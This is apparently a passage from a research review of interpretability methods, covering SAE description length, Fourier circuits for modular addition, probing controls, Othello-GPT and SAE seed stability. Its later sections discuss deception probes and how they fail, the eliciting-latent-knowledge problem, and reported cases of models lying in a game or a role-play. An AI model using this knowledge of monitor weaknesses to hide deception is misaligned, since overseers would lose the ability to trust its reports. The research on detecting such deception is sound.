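Leaving out the residual matters more. Ayonrinde and colleagues set a tolerance and compare SAEs that fall within it, so errors below the tolerance add nothing to the description length. The GPT-2 SAE explained 93 per cent of the variance in the activations, and they acknowledge that comparing it with a lossless code is slightly unfair. A rough calculation suggests it may be very unfair. If the entries were independent and normally distributed, removing 93 per cent of the variance would save about 1.9 bits per entry, or some 1,470 bits in all. The codes take up 1,405 bits,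 so using the SAE to send the activations at full precision would save almost nothing. The SAE gives a much shorter description only if the remaining 7 per cent doesn't matter, which needs a separate check.

Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs to rebuild images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They varied the dictionary size and the number of active latents, then compared the description lengths of SAEs that reached the same reconstruction error. SAEs with small dictionaries and many active latents learned fragments of digits. Those with large dictionaries and few active latents learned something close to whole digits, like the memorised images above. The SAE with the shortest description length fell between these extremes, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

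People readily recognise pen strokes, so the shortest description in this experiment was also a fairly natural one. But the SAEs were compressing pictures, and features of pictures unsurprisingly look like something. The experiment doesn't show whether the shortest description of a language model's activations would also be recognisable.

### A short description for whom?

A short description can be impossible to read. A compressed file of a book is much shorter than the book, but nobody can follow the story in it. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require independent additivity, which means that someone can understand each feature separately and understand several together by combining the separate explanations. Ordinary SAE decoders meet this requirement in a mathematical sense because they add up the latents' directions. A more powerful nonlinear decoder might allow shorter codes,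 but the effect of one latent could then depend on all the others.

Length also depends on what the receiver already knows. "In French" takes nine characters, but a receiver who had never heard of French would also need a dictionary and a grammar. Gauderis and colleagues accept that complexity is subjective because it depends on the interpreter's goals, background beliefs and computing ability.

Probably the best simplicity argument for human-observable features is that people already know what their own concepts mean, so an explanation can use those concepts without defining them, while a postulated feature needs a definition. This shortens the description of what a feature means, but not of how the network represents it. Anyone who wants to reconstruct activations still has to specify the direction for a concept such as French, which has as many entries as the direction of any latent. And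 if a label only roughly matches what the network computes, describing the residual error may use up the bits saved on the definition.

### The case of modular addition

Modular addition is the best-studied case in which an explanation in familiar terms competes with one in internal features. Adding two numbers modulo 113 means taking the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 100 and 50 give 37. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues reported that they had worked out how a small network trained on examples did this.

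The shortest account of the network's behaviour is the task. In several programming languages it can be written "(a+b)%113", which takes 72 bits at 8 bits per character and uses only the two inputs and ordinary arithmetic. A lookup table would need 113 × 113 = 12,769 answers at about 6.8 bits each, or about 87,000 bits. Using the symmetry a + b = b + a would only halve the table. If the network always answers correctly, the formula leaves no residual.

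But the formula doesn't describe the network's activations. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) summarises the computation that Nanda and colleagues and several later groups derived.

1. The first layer represents each number as a position on a few circles. On the circle for frequency k, the number a has the coordinates cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), where p is 113 in this case.
2. Hidden neurons combine the positions of a and b to obtain the cosine and sine for a + b. The remainder takes care of itself, as it does on a clock, where five hours after nine is two.
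3. For each candidate answer c, the network adds up cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) over its frequencies. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

A network needs several frequencies because one frequency barely separates neighbouring answers. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.9985. Adding a second circle with k = 30 increases the smallest gap between the right answer and any other from 0.0015 to about 0.1. These circular coordinates are called Fourier features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that they let a network represent the whole addition table with shared components instead of separate entries, although a network need not follow the formula literally.

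Fourier features make the explanation simpler when the activations are part of what we want to explain. Suppose a network gives each of the 113 numbers an activation with 128 entries, for a total of 14,464 values, and uses five frequencies. Each frequency needs two directions, one for the cosine and one for the sine, so the Fourier account needs ten directions with 1,280 entries in total. That is about an eleventh as many values, plus any residual. The formula "(a+b)%113" doesn't reduce the number of values needed to describe the activations, because it describes only the output.

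The Fourier account also predicts what happens when researchers damage the network. *Grokking Can Be Steered* tests networks after keeping or removing particular input frequencies, and finds that they rely on a small set. The formula for the task can't predict this, because it contains no frequencies to remove. In Gauderis and colleagues' terms, the formula has behavioural faithfulness, because it gives the same outputs as the network, but not explanatory faithfulness, which requires its intermediate steps to match the network's.

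Later researchers corrected and extended the details. Nanda and colleagues showed, by checking the inputs, that the middle layer behaved as if it multiplied sines and cosines, but they did not explain how it did so. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues found that some networks use a different method. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes both. A "clock" circuit computes the angle for a + b, which requires multiplying the coordinates of a by those of b. A "pizza" circuit adds the two positions as arrows from the centre of the circle, without multiplying. Two arrows at right angles add up to an arrow halfway between them, but opposite arrows cancel out, so a pizza circuit's output depends on the difference between a and b as well as on their sum.

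A good fit doesn't always tell these circuits apart. *Grokking Can Be Steered* fitted the clock's formulas to artificial data made with the pizza's, and they explained 81 per cent of the variance. The pizza's formulas explained the same share of artificial clock data. Adding the pizza formulas to the clock formulas was a better test. This raised the explained variance by 19 percentage points for the artificial pizza data but by at most 0.12 points for the trained networks, which therefore seem to be clocks.

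*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that, at a more abstract level, the clock and pizza circuits both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several other numbers. In one pizza network for p = 59, a group of neurons at frequency 15 raises the scores of answers about four apart, because 59/15 is about 3.93. Other groups do the same at different spacings, and together they single out the answer that scores highly in every group. This account is shorter than separate accounts of clocks and pizzas, but it leaves out the difference between them.

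Fourier features are hard to classify as either observable or postulated. They are observable in the sense that anyone can calculate cos(2πka/113) from the input. But nobody would have listed "position on a circle wrapped 30 times" as a label for numbers before looking inside a network, and the choice of frequencies depends on the network. The strict version might admit such features after someone had named them, but it gives no reason to look for them. The tested version handles them easily because people can remove a frequency and check the effect.

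Simplicity therefore favours different features depending on what we want to explain. It strongly favours the observable account of the outputs of a network that adds correctly. But that account doesn't explain the network's activations or the effects of damaging it, so simplicity can't favour it there. Most cases will be less clear-cut, since a language model's behaviour has no nine-character formula and its activations have no known equivalent of the five circles.

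### Simplicity in proofs and in weights

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes another way to test whether an explanation compresses anything, which is to turn it into a proof. Researchers write a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation, and computes an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. A good explanation gives a guarantee close to the real accuracy and takes little computation to verify.

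In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) used explanations of how small transformers find the largest number in a list to prove guarantees about their accuracy. Suppose each list contains four numbers from 0 to 63. Running the network on every list proves its exact accuracy, but there are 64⁴, or nearly 17 million, lists. If the explanation is that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output, one can instead check how the weights treat the 4,096 pairs of numbers and derive a guarantee for whole lists. If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee will be weak.

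Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding led to shorter proofs, and that the closeness of the guarantee could measure how faithful an explanation is. "The largest number in the list" is also a property anyone can observe. It was useful here because the explanation also covered how the weights picked out that number, and the proof verified this against the weights.

The method has not gone much further than toy tasks. Its main obstacle is that every explanation leaves small errors with no apparent pattern, and a proof has to assume they all combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues report that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights.

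Parameter decomposition applies simplicity to the weights instead of the activations. It splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original, and looks for simple components, few of which are active on each input. A component is simple if it uses little computational machinery, which the original method measured by rank, roughly the number of independent directions that a matrix acts on. Without this condition, the whole network could count as a single component, and only one component would ever be active.

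"Few in number" could mean few components for each input or few in total. Filan raised this with Sharkey, one of the method's designers, in the podcast episode *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*. If one input uses components 1, 3 and 5, and another uses 2, 4 and 6, each explanation has three components but the two together have six. Sharkey replied that he wanted the total to be small as well, and expected training to lead inputs to share components where the network did so. Filan pointed out that this seemed to assume a true decomposition for the training to find. Sharkey said he was undecided about that. He suggested that even a hand-designed network may have no true explanation, and that people may just prefer the shortest one.

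*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) restricted the pieces to rank one and treated this as simple enough. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found that some rank-one pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on the sign of their input, suggesting that the restriction was not enough. They added a penalty on how often each piece is used, which favours splitting such pieces during training. They say this worked well enough, but are not confident that it is the best measure of simplicity.

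Bushnaq and colleagues applied their version of parameter decomposition to a language model with 67 million weights. About 10,000 pieces of the weight matrices remained in use, and on average 205 of them mattered at each position in a text. The main rival methods were transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation using sparse latents. Because a transcoder latent and a piece of a weight matrix contain different amounts of machinery, they compared the methods on three counts: active items per module, active items per layer reconstruction, and total active weights. Parameter decomposition did better on all three when each method used its standard training objective, but it no longer had a clear lead when they matched the objectives.

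Bushnaq and colleagues are also strict about which pieces an explanation may leave out. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. An explanation that omits both would be shorter and would still predict the output. They count both as important, however, because removing either one alone changes the output. They require the output to be preserved when any combination of unimportant pieces is removed, including combinations that an adversarial search selects to change the output most.

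The decomposition meets this requirement only partly. The divergence between the reduced model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 25 after 160 steps, though Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable. Even without an adversary, a model with only the pieces that the method rates as important predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. The 205-piece explanation therefore leaves a substantial part of the model's behaviour unexplained.

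### Simple explanations from complicated tools

None of these measures counts the complexity of the tool that finds the explanation. In the scheme of Ayonrinde and colleagues, the receiver gets the codes and the decoder but not the encoder, so the encoder's size would not affect the measured complexity. Bushnaq and colleagues use a separate transformer to decide which pieces matter on each input. Going by the dimensions they report, its main layers have about 400 million weights, roughly six times as many as the whole model they are explaining.

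There is a reasonable case for distrusting complicated interpretability tools. They have more ways to go wrong, and when one produces a strange result, it may be hard to tell whether the network or the tool is responsible. A powerful tool can also add information of its own. For instance, natural language autoencoders train one language model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. Unlike a logistic regression, the first model can invent details that the activations did not contain. On this argument, people should try simple tools first and trust a result less the more complicated the tool behind it.

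One reply to the argument from simplicity is that validation matters more than complexity. AlphaFold is far more complicated than a probe, but biologists trust many of its predictions because they can compare them with measured structures. Simple tools can still lead to false conclusions. Suppose someone reads a small network's weights directly, finds that an opening bracket raises the probability of a closing one, and concludes without further testing that the network has learned to match brackets. Tests with nested brackets might show that it responds only to the most recent bracket and doesn't keep track of how many are open.

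People misread simple models too. Dubova and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Soyer and Hogarth in which academic economists drew faulty inferences from a linear regression with a single variable without noticing.

The reply seems right where validation is possible. This includes the large transformer that Bushnaq and colleagues use, because removing the pieces it rates as unimportant tests its ratings however it produced them. But for some of the questions people most want to answer, such as whether a model is hiding its aims, there are no measured structures to compare the results with. In those cases, a tool's complexity is still a useful warning because it roughly indicates how many assumptions are unchecked. That is a reason to demand more tests of complicated probes as much as of SAEs, but it doesn't indicate whether the feature had a human label beforehand.

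### Does parsimony deserve its standing?

Dubova and colleagues conclude that simplicity can't be a general guide because it is useful for some purposes and harmful for others. An untested drug probably has no effect, so it makes sense to start with the simple assumption that it has none. Aspirin has known effects on the body, so the more complex assumption that it has several side effects may predict better. A simplifying assumption helps when there is independent reason to think it true. Likewise, restricting an explanation to human-observable features should help if networks mostly use properties that people have words for and hurt if they don't, but simplicity is not evidence for either case.

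They also find that models with few components are not reliably easier for people to understand. A nonlinear model with one parameter can produce patterns of any complexity, even the outline of an elephant, and a reader learns almost nothing from that parameter's value. A model with many parameters may be easier to understand if only a few respond to any given input. SAE researchers give much the same argument for replacing an activation's hundreds of entries with a dictionary of thousands.

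Leaving out relevant variables can even reverse a conclusion. Dubova and colleagues give an example in which the price of a LEGO set can appear to rise with the minimum age on the box, fall with it or be unrelated to it, depending on whether the model includes the number and weight of the pieces. All of these variables are observable. An explanation of a network could go wrong in the same way if it includes whether the text is in French but leaves out a related property that nobody thought to label.

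The default version of the preference is partly a rule about which features to try first. Dubova and colleagues describe a simulation in which scientists who chose experiments at random learned better models of the world than scientists who let an inaccurate model guide them. They suggest that it can be better to begin with a complex model, learn as much as possible from the data, and then compress the result. Psychologists did this with some 40 million moral decisions. They used a machine-learning model to find patterns, then revised simpler theories of moral judgment to account for them. A researcher studying a network could likewise fit an SAE first, then look for a short list of labelled properties that predicts nearly as well. Her final explanation might be entirely in human terms, even though she postulated thousands of internal features to find it.

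## What does a probe for a human-labelled concept show?

A list of labelled properties can explain a network only if the network represents them, and researchers usually check this by training a probe for each property. Barez and colleagues place the peak of this work between 2016 and 2019, when researchers probed networks for syntactic categories, semantic roles, sentence length and many other properties. These probes found many kinds of information in activations, but researchers have found it harder to agree on what each finding means.

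### Training and testing a linear probe

To train a probe for French, a researcher labels a set of texts as French or not French, runs the network on them and records the activation h at one layer. The probe gives each text a score:

s = w · h + b

Here w is a direction with as many entries as h, b is a constant, and the dot stands for the readout used in the toy layer. Texts with positive scores count as French. Training leaves the network as it is and adjusts only w and b, to make the average of this loss as small as possible:

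log(1 + e^(−ys))

The label y is 1 for a French text and −1 for any other. With w = (3, 0) and b = 0, the French recipe in the toy layer scores 3 and the English recipe scores −3, so both are on the correct side, with a loss of about 0.05 each. An English text that scored 3 would have a loss of 3.05, because the loss is large for confident mistakes. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, uses this loss to train separate probes at six layers of a language model. It also tries probes that replace the weighted sum with a small neural network.

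The researcher then tests the probe on texts it was not trained on. One measure is accuracy, the share of texts the probe classifies correctly. Another is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen French text scores higher than a randomly chosen text in another language. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score French texts lower than the others.

A probe that performs well shows that a linear function can decode the property from the activations, at least for texts like those in the test. The network may still not use the property, because an activation that preserves most of the input will contain information about many properties that no later layer decodes.

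### What the probe learns by itself

A probe can also succeed by learning the task on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that if activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. To measure how much a probe could learn on its own, they added a control task in which every word in the vocabulary had a random label, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe could get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

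| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate, but the largest one learned random labels nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3 per cent is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probes may be more accurate on the first layer just because it makes individual words easier to identify.

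Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues agreed in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that probes need controls, but objected to how Hewitt and Liang built theirs. The control task gives each word the same label every time, even a word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb in English. The best possible probe for the control task therefore only memorises labels, and the task may be too unlike real language for a fair comparison.

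In the same year, Voita and Titov proposed a different safeguard in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). They measured how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks, and both sides retrain a probe on the labels sent so far. The better the probe predicts the next block, the fewer bits that block takes. With 45 equally likely labels, each label takes about 5.5 bits before the probe has learned anything. Sending the labels for 1,000 words therefore takes a little over 550 bits if the probe becomes nearly perfect after 100 words, but almost 5,000 if it needs 900 words to get there, even though the final accuracy might be the same. Memorisation takes many bits because the probe has to learn each new word separately. Voita and Titov also report that, unlike selectivity,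 the measure doesn't require researchers to tune the probe's size.

Researchers still use control tasks, sometimes designing them to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, so they had learned more than position.

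None of these controls shows that the network uses the property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021) by training models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In some of the training data, a property such as verb tense was no help in finding the answer, but probes could still decode it. Much of the information came from the word representations the models started with. In artificial tasks, probes even decoded properties the researchers had added as random noise. To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers have to intervene, for example by removing the property from the activations.

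### The Othello case

The board game Othello shows how much a probe's success can depend on the choice of labels. Two players, black and white, take turns placing a disc on an eight-by-eight board. Each move flips any opposing discs trapped in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, so a square can change colour many times during a game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each game only as a list of squares, without the rules or a board, and learned to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorisation alone does not explain this accuracy, because a model trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of 0.02 per cent on games it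 had never seen.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best linear probes were right 79.6 per cent of the time, not much better than the 73.3 per cent for linear probes on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer reached 98.3 per cent, against 74.6 per cent for the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represented the board nonlinearly.

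A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was. Linear probes now reached 99.6 per cent accuracy.

Linear probes had failed on the old black and white labels because "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next. If the network stores "mine" along a direction, a linear probe for black needs that direction on half the turns and the opposite direction on the others. The probe can still learn which squares are empty. About 53 per cent of squares were empty in Li and colleagues' data, so a probe that identified all of these and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 76 per cent, roughly what the linear probes achieved. A nonlinear probe can work out the colour by combining "mine" with whose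 turn it is, but it then does part of the calculation itself.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the measurements and compared them with a floor, the accuracy someone could reach by knowing where discs were placed without working out any flips. Its figures imply a floor of about 80 per cent for black and white. The linear probe for those labels scored 74.5 per cent, so it gave no evidence that the network tracks flips. With "mine" and "theirs", the linear probe closed 92 per cent of the gap between the floor and a perfect score.

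| Labels and probe | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | *How High Is 0.6?* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black, white or empty; linear | 79.6% | 75.0% | 74.5% |
| Black, white or empty; nonlinear | 98.3% | 98.7% | 89.2% |
| Mine, yours or empty; linear | not tested | 99.6% | 98.6% |

Interventions confirmed that Othello-GPT uses what the probes decode. Li and colleagues altered activations until their nonlinear probe decoded a chosen disc as flipped, and the model's predictions then mostly fitted the altered board. Nanda and colleagues did the same by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. The predicted set of legal moves then contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 0.12 for Li and colleagues' method and 2.72 without any intervention.

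The board is only part of the explanation, however. From about the middle of the game, the correct set of legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model may also use simpler rules late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the experiments to seven language models and found that all of them learned the layout of the board, with very similar features.

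Othello is good evidence that an observable vocabulary can be the right kind but wrong in its details. The network did represent the squares of the board, as anyone who knew the game might have guessed, but it represented discs as "mine" or "theirs" rather than "black" or "white", the terms people tried first. Nanda and colleagues describe this as the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". The example doesn't count against the strict version of the preference, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can observe "mine" as easily as "black". It is more of a problem for the default version, which needs a criterion for when observable features have failed. Researchers who turned to postulated internal features after the first linear probes would have given up too early. There are only a few other ways to describe an Othello disc, but there may be hundreds for a property of language such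 as politeness.

It may not even be clear whether a representation is linear. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between them. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents distance squared, which is the quantity used in Newton's law.

### When the probe learns something else

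The black-and-white probes failed visibly, but a probe can also score well for the wrong reason, which is more worrying. Suppose that every French text in a training set is a recipe and every other text is English computer code. In the toy layer, the recipes have the activation (1, 1.73) and the code has (−1, −1.73). The French direction, (1, 0), separates them, but the "French cooking" direction, (0.5, 0.87), separates them by twice as much, and training tends to find the direction with the wider gap. The resulting probe would be perfectly accurate on new texts from the same mixture, but it would classify an English recipe as French and a French text about code as not French.

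Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, found similar problems in a widely used image classifier. They trained a probe for each of 148 kinds of object, including horses and cars, using 50 images with the object and 50 without it. They then collected images that each probe wrongly classified as containing its object, and used these as the positive examples for a second probe. The training images for the second "horse" probe included no horses. The second probes still detected the named objects with an average accuracy of 74 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for the ordinary probes and 50 per cent for guessing.

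The paired probes also had similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The probes for sinks and toilets, which tend to appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of only 0.44. Some of the paired probes' similarity follows from the method, because the first probe's mistakes determined what the second one learned, and a cow mistaken for a horse has more in common with a horse than the surrounding field does.

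Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested this more directly by putting the objects in front of random scenes. The accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 82.9 to 55.1 per cent, barely better than guessing. The altered images may be unlike those the network was trained on, which could explain some of the fall. But visualisations also showed that the car probe responded to roads and vegetation, and that the building probe often responded to the upper corners of an image, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. Probes trained to match the object's outline were less accurate on ordinary images, at 63.3 per cent, but their accuracy fell only to 59.0 per cent with new backgrounds.

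Moving activations along the ordinary probe's "dog" direction increased the classifier's predictions for dog breeds about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for most unrelated classes. The direction was evidently related to dogs, but it was also related to other things, and the probe's accuracy did not show how much.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues argue that confirmation bias makes these errors easy to overlook. People who train a probe for horses tend to assume that it detects horses, but a direction found without labels comes with no such assumption. As a result, researchers often scrutinise directions found by unsupervised methods but seldom question those found from labelled examples. This weakens one advantage of starting with a human label. The label makes it easy to notice that a probe is inaccurate, but it can discourage people from checking what an accurate probe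 has learned. If postulated features must pass tests before they appear in an explanation, as the tested version requires, probe directions should have to pass the same tests.

### When people cannot supply the labels

Researchers who suspect that a probe for horses is detecting fields can test it on images of horses on beaches, but they can't run a test like this for a property that nobody can check. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center, describes this problem. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. If a thief steals the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera, the video will look normal, but the system's internal state might contain the information that the diamond is gone.

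To get this information, developers could train a second system, the reporter, to answer questions from the predictor's internal state. They would train it on cases where people can tell whether the diamond is there. They would hope it learns to translate what the predictor has computed into an honest answer. But it might instead become what Christiano and colleagues call a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe. The two reporters give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so no number of correct labels can distinguish them. If people mislabel a few cases because the video fooled them, the human simulator will fit the labels better than the honest reporter.

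A linear probe trained on labels for "true" could learn "people think this is true" without anyone noticing. The probe is probably too simple to simulate a person watching a video, but it doesn't need to if the network already represents what people would believe. A language model trained on human writing plausibly represents this, since predicting what people will write often depends on their beliefs, true or false.

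One possible solution is to do without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried this with contrast-consistent search, which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They turned each question into two versions, one answered "yes" and the other "no", and recorded the activations for both. They also subtracted the average activation of each group, so that a probe could not simply detect the words "yes" and "no". The probe assigns the two versions probabilities p₁ and p₂, and training minimises

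(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to one. The second prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything, because probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a total of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

Properties other than truth also behave consistently in this way, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). A probe can track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it ends with the word "banana". It can assign 1 to the "yes" version and 0 to the "no" version if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. The loss is then exactly zero, although the probe in this example detects only how the question ends.

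The proof leaves open whether training would find such a probe in practice, because the activations might not contain the right combination in linear form. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding "banana" or "shed" at random to the ends of questions about film reviews, and the probes often learned to distinguish the two words instead of telling good reviews from bad ones. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes often learned Alice's opinion. This is close to the human simulator problem, since the probe has found what somebody thinks rather than what is true. Without labels, the search tends to pick up the most prominent feature, and a person has to work out afterwards what it is, much as with an SAE latent.

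### Deception probes

Researchers especially want a probe for deception because a sufficiently capable deceptive model might behave just like an honest one. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions and obtained AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on other examples of deception. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) also reports AUROCs above 0.96 on clean benchmarks, but describes the probes as very fragile when the kind of text changes. Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) found that the average AUROC outside the original domain fell to 0.376 after further training of the models, although that training had not targeted the probes.

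*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe for the truth can score below 0.5 because its training labels were ambiguous, even if the model hasn't learned to hide the truth. In a simple game, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a speaker who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model earns rewards for telling allies the truth and giving rivals the opposite answer. With allies, the true bit and the rewarded answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those conversations gets the same labels whichever of the two it is meant to detect. With rivals, the two are always opposites, so a probe that has learned to detect the rewarded answer will score below 0.5 when tested on the true bit.

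Jayabahu trained a version of Gemma-2-9B that lied to the rival in every test conversation. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on those with rivals, so it ranked nearly every pair of true and false examples in the wrong order. But a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be decoded from them. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have detected a stored copy of the prompt, which stated the bit openly. In versions of the game where the model had to infer the bit, none of the models lied reliably enough for a comparison.

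The usual test on held-out data doesn't remove the ambiguity. For one version of the prompt, Jayabahu compared two probes for Llama-3.1-8B that both classified ally conversations perfectly. On the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080.

In the game, as in the vault, two properties agree wherever labels are easy to obtain but differ in the cases that matter. Jayabahu could fix the problem by adding labelled rival conversations, because the experiment supplied the secret bit. Developers don't have such labels when they worry that a model is deceiving them about something they can't check.

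Even when people can read the whole conversation, they may not be able to label it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, are interested in strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A false statement is not enough, because the label also depends on the model's beliefs and goals. They find three main ways in which apparent examples of deception can mislead:

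- The behaviour may be a reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have no aim of making Alice believe anything, much as an opossum that plays dead is not planning to fool a predator.
- The model may be playing a role. One benchmark casts it as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro duly denied the breach, but it surrounded the denial with descriptions of the agent's posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story.
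- The prompt may have changed what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to get it to say otherwise. Its statement that it was Qwen was false, but perhaps not a lie.

One remedy is to take the labels from models' written reasoning, where they sometimes state that they intend to deceive. Smith and colleagues think this is reasonable for current models but incomplete. Any deception that a model doesn't write down would be labelled honest, and a probe trained on these labels might detect only written talk of deception. Another remedy is to train a false belief into a model and then train it to lie about that belief, but researchers would still need to check that the model held the belief. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can currently test whether probes trained on simple lies work on strategic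 deception, though they don't claim that the probes will fail. An SAE latent labelled "deception" would have the same problem, since testing the label would require the same missing examples.

Even perfect labels might not enable a probe to find an internal feature for deception. Smith and colleagues compare deception to the discovered attack, a chess tactic. A program may use the tactic so often that its opponents learn to expect it, yet find each attack through a separate search of possible moves, without any internal feature for discovered attacks. Deception might likewise be a pattern that people can observe in a model's behaviour but that has no single counterpart inside the model.

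Some evidence suggests that one probe can't cover every kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in their performance. The best single probe for all types of deception improved AUROC by only 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type improved it by 0.108. The second figure is optimistic because it relies on choosing probes after seeing the results. But on synthetic data, probes chosen in advance for a known type of deception also often beat the baseline.

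## Are sparse-autoencoder features found in the network or made by the method?

Like contrast-consistent search, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels. A latent might reflect something in the network, or it might exist only because of the dictionary size, sparsity and random seed that researchers chose for the SAE.

If latents are discoveries, researchers should find the same ones when they train an SAE from a different random start, with a larger dictionary or with a different design. The latents should disappear when the network under study has random weights, because such a network has learned nothing. They also should not depend on arbitrary settings. Even a latent that passed all these checks might be an artefact, since every SAE could share the same bias. For example, changing the random start does not change the sparsity penalty that favoured "red cube" over "red" and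 "cube".

These checks test for an ideal that Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call "canonical" in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. A canonical set of features is unique, complete and atomic (none of its features breaks down into smaller ones).

### Changing the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random seeds, which determine the starting weights. Because latents have no natural order, Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair them across the two SAEs in the way that maximizes the average cosine similarity between partners. They did this once for the encoders and once for the decoders. They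 counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

Two SAEs trained on a small model shared only 42 per cent of their latents, and two SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. Among nine SAEs trained on the small model with different seeds, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

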